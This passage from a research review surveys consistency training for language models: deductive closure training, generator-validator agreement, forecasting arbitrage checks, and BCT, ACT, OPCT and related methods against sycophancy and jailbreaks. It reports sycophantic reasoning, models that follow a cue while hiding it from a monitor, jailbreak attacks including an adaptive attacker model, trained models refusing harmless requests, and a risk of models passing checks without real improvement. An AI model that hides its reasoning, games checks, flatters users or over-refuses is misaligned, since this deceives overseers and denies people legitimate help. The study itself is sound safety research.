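Akyürek and colleagues also proved that a simplified version of the method improves accuracy under two conditions. The first is that a claim the model writes is correct with probability at least $p^*$. The second is that seeing a correct related claim multiplies the model's chance of answering a new question correctly by at least $1/p^*$, on average. For example, if $p^*$ is 0.8 and the model is normally right 40% of the time, a correct related claim would have to raise that to at least 50%. The simplified version omits the consistency check, so this guarantee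 depends on correct related claims being helpful, not on coherence.

Deductive closure training is especially useful when someone supplies new facts. After ordinary fine-tuning on sentences such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", the model correctly answered only 2.2% of reversed questions, such as who Karen Lawrence's child is. Deductive closure training raised this to 48.3% but lowered accuracy in the original direction from 95.3% to 87.9%. On MQUAKE, which tests the consequences of invented facts, the model answered up to 41.7% of questions correctly after learning ten such facts with this method, compared with 0.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. With 1,000 facts, the method's best score was 15.4%.

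The facts in MQUAKE are false, so a model succeeds there by giving answers that are consistent with false information. Akyürek and colleagues warn that the method could make models better at producing consistent misinformation. All three of their main experiments concern factual knowledge, so they don't measure spillover to unrelated skills such as mathematics or programming.

### Generators and validators

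A model can also contradict itself by rejecting its own answer. In 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) measured how often a model's judgment as a "validator" matched the answer it gave as a "generator". GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time.

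To keep the model from passing by approving everything, Li and colleagues asked it for both a right and a wrong answer to some questions, and on other tasks had it choose between two options in random order. They then fine-tuned Alpaca-30B on the cases where generator and validator agreed, and repeated the process with the improved model. Pres and colleagues identified this filter-and-train shortcut in much of the earlier work on consistency.

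The table shows averages over six tasks, ranging from arithmetic to answering harmful questions safely, and the results for one of them, plan arithmetic. In that task, the model must change one number in an equation to reach a new total.

| Training | Consistency | Generator score | Validator accuracy | Plan arithmetic: consistency | Plan arithmetic: generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 63.9% | 79.9% | 71.2% | 44.1% |
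| All responses, unfiltered | 63.4% | 64.2% | 81.1% | 71.9% | 43.4% |
| Consistent responses, round 1 | 85.9% | 76.4% | 87.2% | 82.4% | 63.1% |
| Consistent responses, round 2 | 93.0% | 77.5% | 88.3% | 96.9% | 62.5% |
| Consistent responses, round 3 | 94.1% | 73.9% | 88.4% | 97.0% | 47.5% |

Filtering helped, since training on unfiltered responses changed little. Nearly all the accuracy gain came in the first round. Over the next two rounds, consistency rose by 8 points while the generator's average score fell by 2.5. On plan arithmetic, the generator lost most of its earlier gain even as its consistency reached 97%.

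The first round probably worked because agreement between the generator and the validator is a sign of quality. On factual questions, the consistent answers were right about 10% more often than the inconsistent ones. When either the generator or the validator is much stronger, agreement mostly reflects the stronger one's ability, and only the weaker one can learn from it. Li and colleagues use this to explain why training improved the validator on factual questions but barely changed the generator, which went from 66.3% to 67.5%.

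The largest gain was in behaviour, on a task that asked the model to stay in character when given an instruction that conflicted with its persona's beliefs. The generator's score, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 41.8% to 83.7%. Ordinary arithmetic improved from 66.8% to 72.7%.

Results with the smaller Alpaca-7B were weaker. Consistency rose on both tasks tested, but accuracy did not always rise too, perhaps because too many of the smaller model's consistent answers were wrong. Li and colleagues also tested the 30B model on new writing styles, question sources and kinds of harmful request. Consistency improved by about 15 points on average, but they didn't report whether accuracy did.

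### Forecasting

Forecasts are a natural place to use coherence, because nobody can check them until the event happens. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models for the probabilities of related events and tested them against ten rules. They measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. For an event and its opposite, with forecasts $p$ and $q$, the guaranteed profit is

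$$-2\log\Big(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\Big)$$

If a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning, the arbitrage profit is about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of that size or larger as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed this check on more than half of the questions.

They then compared these violations with accuracy on events that had already happened. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. In the table, a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

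| Check | Prediction-market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase: same event, same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation: P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| For comparison: errors on MMLU | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Results on conditional checks correlated most strongly with accuracy, perhaps because these checks are harder to pass without knowing anything. Answering 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. The sample of forecasters was small, and some of the correlation may arise because better models are better at both tasks.

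Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster to test whether consistency itself improves forecasts. It asks GPT-4o-mini about several related events, finds the coherent forecasts a trader would use to exploit the originals, and returns the corrected forecast for the original question. Its forecasts became more consistent on the rules it enforced, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate. Like the voting experiments, this one doesn't show what training would do, but Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better.

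This is roughly what the theory would predict. In the example above, the correction changes 50% and 60% to about 45% and 55%. The trader's profit equals the improvement in the forecaster's total logarithmic score, another measure of accuracy, so the correction raises that total by about 0.01 whoever wins. But the guarantee applies only to the total. If the candidate wins, lowering the original forecast from 50% to 45% makes that forecast less accurate. A forecaster that returns only one answer from each set therefore has no guaranteed improvement, and even the guaranteed improvement in the total is tiny.

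### How much of the gain comes from coherence

The other methods in this section produced much larger gains than that, so they probably did more than remove contradictions.

Akyürek and colleagues' results allow a rough test. They gave their model 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". They reported how often the model called both claims true, how often it labelled both correctly, and its overall accuracy. Those figures are enough to calculate how often it called both claims false and how often it labelled both incorrectly, because a model that gives both claims the same label is right about exactly one.

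| Labels given to the pair | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 36.8% | 49.6% |
| Both "true" | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| Both "false" | 18.4% | 27.6% |
| Both wrong | 10.4% | 3.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 63.2% | 73.0% |

The model labelled both claims true much less often but both false more often, so the share of pairs with matching labels fell by only 6 points, from 52.8% to 46.8%. Even if the model then labelled both claims correctly in all of that 6% of pairs, accuracy would rise by just 3 points, because it already had one claim right in each. The other 6.8 points of the 9.8-point gain correspond to a drop in pairs where the model had called the true claim false and the false claim true. Those labels didn't contradict each other, so a consistency check on the pair alone would not have detected the errors.

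A version trained on contradictions but not implications supports the same conclusion. It labeled both claims true in only 12.0% of pairs, the lowest rate of any version, but its accuracy was 72.0%, slightly below the full method's.

The larger gains more likely come from the better evidence or training data that these methods give the model. ICM shows the model many other examples before it labels each one, deductive closure training has it consider what would follow from a claim, and Li and colleagues' filter discards answers that are more likely to be wrong. ArbitrageForecaster does little more than adjust probabilities to make them consistent, and it is the only method that did not reliably improve accuracy.

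ICM is the clearest example of capability spillover among these methods, since Wen and colleagues developed it to supervise models that outperform people. It performed as well as training on correct answers, but no better. It therefore affects capabilities mainly by letting developers get similar results without labels, which matters most when good labels are expensive or impossible to get.

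## Training models to ignore leading questions and jailbreak text: BCT and ACT

BCT and ACT, the two main methods of training for invariance to framing, teach a model to treat a prompt wrapped in leading or jailbreak text as if that text weren't there. In the original experiments, they made models less sycophantic and better at refusing disguised harmful requests, but did not reliably make them more capable. MMLU scores rose by a point or two on some models and fell by a similar amount on others, and the strongest model probably lost about five points after training against jailbreaks.

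### Copying the clean response

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first of the two methods, BCT, to deal with misleading chains of thought. A model that gives in to a user's suggestion rarely mentions it and instead argues for the suggested answer, so someone reading the argument can't tell where the answer came from.

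Suppose the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and offers two options, (A) 14 and (B) 7. BCT has three steps:

1. The model answers the clean prompt. It works through the division and picks B, and the developer saves the whole response, including the reasoning.
2. The developer creates a wrapped prompt by adding a cue, such as a sentence in which the user says that A seems right.
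3. The developer fine-tunes the model to give the saved response to the wrapped prompt.

For one pair of prompts, the loss that training minimizes is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}(\theta)=-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{wrapped}}),\qquad y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

where $\pi_{\theta_0}$ is the original model, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $y$ is the saved response. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write $y$ in reply to the wrapped prompt. The saved response is a pseudo-label, so nobody has to supply the correct answer.

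Chua and colleagues chose the suggested option at random, so the user was sometimes right. If the user had always been wrong, the model could have learned to reject whatever the user suggested.

### Nine biases in GPT-3.5

The BCT training data for GPT-3.5 included 10,000 pairs of wrapped prompts and clean responses, half of them with a chain of thought. It also included 10,000 ordinary instructions with GPT-3.5's own replies, to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions. The only cue in training was a user's suggested answer, phrased in many ways. The tests used different question sets and eight other cues.

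Some of the effect might come from extra fine-tuning of any kind. To measure this, Chua and colleagues trained a control model on clean prompts paired with its own clean responses.

Their *biased reasoning rate* is how much more often a model picks a particular wrong answer when a cue points to it. GPT-3.5 picked the wrong answer 12.5% of the time on clean prompts and 35.5% when the user suggested it, so its rate was 23%. "Are you sure?" and the order of the options don't point to a particular answer, so for these the rate is how often the model changed its answer.

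| Cue | GPT-3.5 | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| An example in the prompt has a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| A black square marks the right answers in the examples, then a wrong one | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Bets that turned out well or badly by luck | 34% | 33% | 25% |
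| A wrong answer already in the model's side of the chat | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

BCT nearly eliminated the effect of the cue it trained on and weakened the effects of most others. The control accounts for about a third of the improvement, 7 of the 20 points on the trained cue and 5 of the 16 on the rest. The effect of option order hardly changed. BCT can't target it directly because a list of options always has some order, so there is no clean prompt to copy responses from.

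BCT also reduced coherent arguments for wrong answers, the errors that people would find hardest to catch. Chua and colleagues read 971 chains of thought on MMLU questions without knowing which model had written each one. Of those from GPT-3.5, 27.2% contained a coherent argument for the wrong answer suggested by the cue, compared with 21.9% for the control and 15.1% after BCT.

In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained two newer open models with BCT and found that they mentioned the cue less often even when they still followed it. This side effect works against the original aim and makes the remaining errors harder for a monitor to detect. The saved responses never mention a cue, so BCT discourages the model from mentioning one whether or not it affects the answer.

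### What happened to GPT-3.5's other abilities

After BCT, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 59.0% on prompts where the user suggested a wrong answer. On clean prompts it fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, which is within the margin of error, and the control scored 61.1%. These results are very close to what the theory predicts. If the small loss on clean prompts is real, BCT raises overall accuracy only when more than about one question in nine contains a wrong suggestion.

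The benefit was larger when users challenged a correct answer. When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-3.5 kept its correct answers 50.5% of the time before training and 83.0% after, compared with 61.4% for the control. The model had answered correctly before the challenge, so the gain comes from eliciting an ability it already had. Users who challenge a chatbot's answers would still find it noticeably more reliable.

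Other tests showed little change or a loss:

- **Following instructions.** The score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following, stayed at about 8.4 out of 10. Without the 10,000 ordinary instructions it dropped slightly.
- **Learning from examples.** With three worked examples in the prompt, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 74% to 71%, and it fell just as far for the control.
- **Repeating a user's mistakes on purpose.** Some tasks require this, such as copying out a text that contains small errors. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, compared with 49.5% for the control. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to ignore instructions that looked misleading.
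- **Answering reworded questions.** The model's answers to ten versions of the same question were no more consistent than before. Their entropy, a measure of disagreement that is zero when all the answers match, went from 1.01 to 1.10 bits for both BCT and the control.

The result on reworded questions makes a large spillover less likely. If BCT had made the model's answers more stable in general, it might have improved accuracy, as training on majority votes does. The stability carried over to other misleading cues, but apparently no further.

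The cues in these tests always pointed to wrong answers, so the results don't show how often the trained model ignored a user who was right.

### Copying the clean activations

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared BCT with a new method, ACT, which works on the model's internal activations. They first checked whether matching activations would help. As Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, processed a wrapped prompt, they overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. When they overwrote only one layer, the rate was 65%.

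ACT trains the model to produce those activations by itself. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{wrapped}})-\mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{clean}})\big)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $h$ is the *residual stream*, a list of numbers that each layer of the network receives, adds to and passes on. At token position $t$ and layer $l$, the loss squares the differences between corresponding numbers in the two lists and adds up the squares. For the lists (2, 1) and (1, 3), this squared distance is 1 + 4 = 5. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average of this distance over layers and positions.

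The target is computed with the original weights, $\theta_0$, and the stop-gradient operation, sg, prevents training from changing it. Otherwise, training could reduce the distance by making the clean activations more like the wrapped ones, or by making both equally meaningless.

The two prompts differ in length, so ACT also needs a rule for which positions to compare. Irpan and colleagues use only the longest stretch of text that is identical at the end of both prompts. This stretch covers the whole divisor question and its options if the user's opinion comes before them, but may be only the marker that ends the prompt if the opinion comes last. Matching at every position made training unstable. Using only the shared ending weakens ACT against jailbreaks that add text at the end, but ACT still had some effect on them.

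ACT never trains on a response, so it doesn't show the model what to write. It also changes the model differently from BCT. When Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses on Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart, while ACT barely reduced the BCT loss. Combining the methods against jailbreaks worked about as well as BCT alone.

### Sycophancy and MMLU scores

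Irpan and colleagues tested four open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger commercial model, with its reasoning mode off. They trained the models on multiple-choice questions in which the user preferred a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer on MMLU questions, and its accuracy on the same test without any cues.

| Model | Avoids wrong answer: untrained | ACT | BCT | MMLU: untrained | ACT | BCT |
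|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 58.6% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

Both methods raised the Gemma models' resistance by about 10 to 15 points. On Gemma 2 2B, ACT achieved about 40% of the improvement from overwriting the activations directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash was already hard to mislead, and only BCT clearly helped it.

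The paper reports that BCT did not harm MMLU performance and raised the scores of the two 27B models by about two standard errors. The full results are more mixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.2 points with BCT, though that could be chance. With ACT, it lost 2.5 points and Gemma 2 2B lost 2.4, and both losses are too large to be explained by sampling error. Averaged over the five models, MMLU scores rose by 0.4 points with BCT and fell by 0.3 with ACT.

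### Why some scores rose

The gains surprised Irpan and colleagues, especially those from ACT. They guess that training a model to ignore irrelevant facts may help it concentrate on relevant ones, or that ACT may prepare the model for multiple-choice questions.

The training questions had the same multiple-choice format as MMLU, so practice with that format might explain higher MMLU scores. But Chua and colleagues' control model had the same practice without any misleading cues, and its accuracy on clean prompts did not improve. Irpan and colleagues had no such control.

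Their results for Gemma 3 27B also count against both guesses. Its MMLU score rose from 81.4% to 82.7% after BCT against jailbreaks, slightly more than after BCT against sycophancy. The jailbreak training used harmful requests and refusals, so it gave the model no practice at answering multiple-choice questions or setting aside a user's opinion about a fact. A third method, which trained the model to prefer its response to the clean prompt over its response to the wrapped one, raised the score to 82.9%. Because such different kinds of training produced nearly the same gain, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as light fine-tuning on the model's own behaviour. The starting score, which is the same in every comparison, could also have been low by chance. For the sycophancy runs, the researchers also tried several learning rates and reported the best result, chosen partly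 for MMLU accuracy.

A later rerun, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026), found no general gain. It trained five open models with each method to reduce sycophancy, and their MMLU scores changed by between −1.5 and +0.5 points. On Gemma 3 27B, the score rose 0.4 points with BCT and did not change with ACT, whereas Irpan and colleagues had seen gains of 0.9 and 1.9 points.

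In that rerun, the ACT results are more informative than the BCT results. Averaged over the five models, ACT reduced the biased reasoning rate on MMLU questions to 3% of its original level, but accuracy on clean prompts did not improve. If learning to ignore irrelevant opinions helped a model attend to relevant facts, accuracy should have risen. BCT left the rate at 95% of its original level, so it changed the models too little to provide much evidence about side effects. The reason for BCT's small effect is unclear, but Gautam and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, on 4,000 prompts.

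They also tested GSM8K, TruthfulQA and the common-sense test HellaSwag. The average of the three scores never rose after BCT or ACT and fell by at most 1.3 points. These figures may be unreliable. Both Gemma models had the same average, to three decimal places, before training and after every kind of training, which suggests that the tests may have used the untrained models by mistake. Qwen3-8B scored only 56.6% on GSM8K before training, although Althoubi measured 84.4% for it on the harder MATH-500 with reasoning off, so many of its GSM8K answers were probably cut short or in the wrong format.

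### Jailbreaks and refusals

A jailbreak is text that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, for example by presenting the request as role-play. Irpan and colleagues wrapped harmful requests in several kinds of jailbreak and kept the cases where the model refused the original request but answered the wrapped one. This left 830 to 1,330 training examples per model.

The table shows how often jailbreaks succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, and how often each model answered WildJailbreak requests that look harmful but are not.

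| Model | Attacks that succeed: untrained | ACT | BCT | Harmless requests answered: untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% | 95.2% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% | 93.3% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% | 98.1% | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 97.1% | 100.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |

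BCT was much more effective than ACT at stopping jailbreaks, but it made every model more likely to refuse harmless requests. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT cut the attack success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model went from answering nearly all of one set of harmless requests to fewer than three in four. On XSTest, a second set of harmless requests, the share it answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9%. ACT caused smaller drops on both sets.

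Ordinary users would run into wrong refusals less often than these results suggest, because both sets consist of requests chosen to look dangerous. Some other BCT settings gave less protection but also fewer wrong refusals. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training data, as developers normally do, would help, but they did not test this.

BCT against jailbreaks may also have reduced general knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 85.4% on MMLU after this training. The paper gives no matching score from before training, but the model scored 90.3% before training in the sycophancy experiments, so it appears to have lost about five points. In the same comparison, Gemma 3 4B scored 65.9% both before and after.

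Gautam and colleagues reran BCT and did not reproduce its earlier success against jailbreaks. The average success rate of attacks on ClearHarm was 35% before training and 36% after, and the rate for Gemma 3 27B went from 49% to 51%. After filtering, however, the training sets contained only 65 to 175 harmful requests per model, each with up to four jailbreak wrappings.

### Fresh and stale training data

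Developers usually deal with sycophancy and jailbreaks by fine-tuning on a fixed set of good responses. Irpan and colleagues argue that such data goes stale in two ways. *Specification staleness* occurs when a company changes its guidelines but the responses still follow the old guidelines. *Capability staleness* occurs when the responses came from a weaker model, so training on them makes the newer model worse.

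BCT avoids the first problem by design. In a post about the work, Irpan, Turner and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants refusals to sound more straightforward. The developer would have to regenerate every response in a fixed dataset. BCT instead trains on the model's clean responses, which already have the new tone, and extends that tone to the wrapped prompts. They recommend BCT over ACT for most purposes, mainly because it simplifies training.

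The evidence on capability staleness is less clear. In one experiment, Irpan and colleagues trained the models to resist sycophancy using responses from GPT-3.5 instead of the models' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash's MMLU score fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, close to the 67.9% that GPT-3.5 itself scored on Chua and colleagues' sample of MMLU questions. Flash also became more sycophantic.

But Gemma 2 2B, which was already weaker than GPT-3.5, also got worse, falling from 61.0% to 52.8%. The stronger Gemma 2 27B did not. The age or weakness of the data therefore can't be the whole explanation. Irpan and colleagues leave open the possibility that a mismatch in answering style between the model that wrote the data and the model trained on it may also matter.

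In the jailbreak experiments, the stale responses came from the previous generation of Google's models, and the difference was much smaller. MMLU scores were 0.5 to 1.6 points lower with stale data than with BCT. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more of the harmless WildJailbreak requests after training on stale data (87.5%) than after BCT (73.1%), but more attacks also succeeded (11.2% against 2.9%).

A developer who switches from badly outdated data to BCT will thus end up with a more capable model, but only because the old data was doing damage. Compared with no training, fresh data gave no reliable gain, and it doesn't always prevent a loss. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) found that BCT sharply lowered the general ability of the open model gpt-oss-20b, which they attribute to saving all the responses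 before training starts.

### When the clean response is wrong

BCT and ACT both assume that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. If it doesn't, training copies its mistakes too. Chua and colleagues accepted this risk because checking the answers would have required labels, which BCT is meant to avoid. Only 58.6% of GPT-3.5's chain-of-thought answers were right on BIG-Bench Hard, one of the question sets used for training, so training the model on its saved responses from that set often meant training it to repeat a mistake.

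If the model complied with the clean form of a harmful request, jailbreak training on that response would teach it to comply. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only the requests that the model refused in their clean form. This filter still requires some human judgement about what counts as a good response. The method also works only if the model has enough good behaviour to copy. Africa and Mani found that consistency training can make a model more sycophantic or deceptive if it already behaves that way on clean prompts.

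## Later versions of framing-invariance training and their effect on general ability

In 2026, three research groups published new versions of framing-invariance training. Most of the new methods reduced sycophancy more than BCT did in the same experiments, but none clearly made a model better at answering ordinary questions. The only large changes in general ability were losses, and the worst came from training on fixed responses to jailbreaks.

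Pres and colleagues sort these methods by what they are designed to match: the model's outputs, its activations, or how often it shows a particular behaviour. On-policy consistency training (OPCT) matches outputs, as BCT does, but doesn't rely on saved responses.

### Learning from the model's own responses

OPCT uses two copies of the same model, a student that is being trained and a teacher that supervises it. It repeats three steps:

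1. The student answers the wrapped prompt.
2. The teacher, which sees the clean prompt instead, works out how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer.
3. Training makes the student less likely to write tokens that the teacher considers unlikely.

For one pair of prompts, the loss is the average of

$$\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x_{\text{wrapped}},\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x_{\text{clean}},\,y_{<t})}$$

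over answers $y$ that the student writes. Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. This average is called the reverse KL divergence. Suppose the user suggests that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 14, and the student then answers 14 with probability 0.6 and 7 with probability 0.4. The teacher, which hasn't seen the suggestion, gives 14 a probability of 0.1 and 7 a probability of 0.9. An answer of 14 adds log(0.6/0.1) = 1.79 to the loss, an answer of 7 adds log(0.4/0.9) = −0.81, and the average is 0.75. It falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

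OPCT should damage other abilities less than BCT does. BCT trains the model to reproduce one particular text, including wording unrelated to the user's suggestion, and a model that sees the same text repeatedly can memorize it. OPCT changes the student little where it already agrees with the teacher. It also corrects the student partway through its own mistakes. BCT can't teach a model to recover after it starts giving in to the user, because the saved responses contain no examples of this.

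OPCT can't give the student knowledge or good behaviour that the teacher lacks. It also takes more compute per example, because the student generates new answers throughout training.

### OPCT against sycophancy

Han and colleagues compared OPCT with fixed-data training on Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-30B and gpt-oss-20b, three models from different families. In the sycophancy experiments, the fixed-data method was effectively BCT under a different name. On average, the models gave the user's suggested wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after fixed-data training and 8.1% after OPCT.

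The biased reasoning rate, which leaves out wrong answers the models would have chosen anyway, fell from 10.3% to 2.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 13.3% to 3.5% for Nemotron-30B, and from 5.6% to 1.2% for gpt-oss-20b.

Accuracy rose on the biased prompts but hardly moved on the clean ones. In the published results, Qwen3-8B chose the designated wrong answer on 6.2% of clean prompts before OPCT and 6.1% after. Each four-option test question appeared three times, once for each wrong answer, so the total error rate is about three times as high. That puts clean-prompt accuracy at roughly 81.4% before training and 81.7% after. The same calculation gives changes of less than a percentage point for the other two models. OPCT therefore helped the models use their existing knowledge when a user was misleading them, but did not add to that knowledge.

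In these experiments the user's suggestion was always wrong, in both training and testing. If the models had simply learned to reject it, they would have chosen the suggested answer less often than on clean prompts, and the biased reasoning rate would have been negative. Instead, the rate stayed slightly positive for all three models. Even so, the tests don't show how the models respond when the user is right.

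### OPCT against jailbreaks

BCT and OPCT both stopped nearly all of a fixed set of jailbreaks. To make the test harder, Han and colleagues trained a separate attacker model against each defended model. For each harmful request, the attacker had eight sessions of five attempts and could revise its attempt after each reply.

The paper's abstract gives a defence rate of nearly 99% for OPCT and 87% for BCT. The detailed results are slightly better, at 99.6% and 90.4%. The untrained models resisted about 4% of the time. BCT did worst on the two Qwen models, where the attacker succeeded on 16.9% and 12.0% of requests.

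The next table shows how jailbreak training affected general ability. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

| Model | Training | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | None | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| | BCT | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| | OPCT | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
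| | BCT | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| | OPCT | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| | BCT | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| | OPCT | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

OPCT damaged general ability much less than BCT did overall, but Qwen3-8B still lost 19 points on GPQA Diamond and 22 on MATH-500, and all three models got worse at following instructions. The only gain, 2.5 points on GPQA Diamond for the smallest model, is within the margin of error.

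The abstract also reports that fixed-data training caused a 28-point drop on MATH-500, but it doesn't name the model or the type of training. No model in the table lost 28 points. The figure may refer to gpt-oss-20b after sycophancy training, when fixed data lowered its scores on the three tests by 15 to 35 points and OPCT kept them within about 7 points of the original. It could also be the average gap between the two methods after jailbreak training, when the models averaged 50.6% on MATH-500 with BCT and 78.7% with OPCT.

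The collapse of gpt-oss-20b probably had more to do with how the researchers applied BCT than with invariance to framing. Han and colleagues report that BCT made this model refuse many harmless requests, which could lower its score on any test. The BCT runs also made five to nine passes through the same saved responses, at a learning rate ten times higher than OPCT's. Fewer passes and a lower learning rate might have preserved more of the model's ability.

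In the sycophancy experiments, the fixed set of training data included responses from gpt-oss-20b that had reached the length limit and were stored without a separate reasoning section. Training on them taught the model to skip its reasoning, and its performance collapsed. The researchers removed about 2,000 of the 14,222 examples and retrained the model, but the 15-to-35-point losses occurred even after this change.

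Han and colleagues also used OPCT to train models to offer safety information unprompted. They gave the teacher an extra fact, such as that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes, and trained the student to answer as if it had been given the fact too. The training facts covered areas such as medicines and chemicals, and the test facts covered animals, children and the outdoors. OPCT beat fixed-data training on two of three models and matched it on the third. This elicitation is useful because the models learned to bring up relevant knowledge without a reminder, but it did not raise their scores on the three general tests.

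### Matching attention and MLP activations

ACT compares the residual stream. Gautam and colleagues also tried two other targets inside each layer: attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then processes each token separately.

Attention consistency training (AttCT) trains the model to distribute its attention over the question in the same way whether or not a misleading cue is present. Its loss is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of attention weights, a measure that is zero when they are identical. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the MLP's activations using

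$$1-\frac{\tilde h\cdot h}{\|\tilde h\|\,\|h\|}$$

where $h$ is the list of activations on the clean prompt and $\tilde h$ is the list on the wrapped prompt. This is zero when the two lists point in the same direction, even if one is larger than the other. Both methods average over layers and over the tokens that the two prompts share.

Averaged over five models, AttCT cut the biased reasoning rate on a held-out test to 2% of its original level, ACT to 4%, MLPCT to 19% and BCT to 78%. These gains mostly did not carry over to another test, in which users describe themselves and their views before asking a question. The models gave sycophantic answers on that test 90% of the time before training and 78% to 84% of the time afterwards. A model with no sycophancy would score 50%.

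The changes in MMLU accuracy, in percentage points, were small and went in both directions:

| Model | BCT | ACT | AttCT | MLPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −1.5 | +0.1 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.4 | 0.0 | +1.5 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | +0.5 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Average | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.6 | −0.3 |

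The paper reports that every model stayed within 0.02% of its original performance, but that figure is probably a mistake for two percentage points. AttCT's average gain of 0.6 points is the best sign of spillover, but it comes almost entirely from two models. It would also be surprising if AttCT alone improved general knowledge, because Gautam and colleagues found that AttCT, MLPCT and ACT all shift a model's internal activations in similar directions.

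Another of their experiments suggests that the training mostly elicits answers the model could already give. They took questions that an ACT-trained model got right but the original model got wrong because it followed the user's suggestion. Copying the trained model's activations at a single layer into the original model corrected 78% of those answers.

AttCT also lowered the average success rate of jailbreaks on ClearHarm from 35% to 27%, but it raised the rate on Qwen3-4B from 6% to 27%.

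### Transfer between problems, and where it fails

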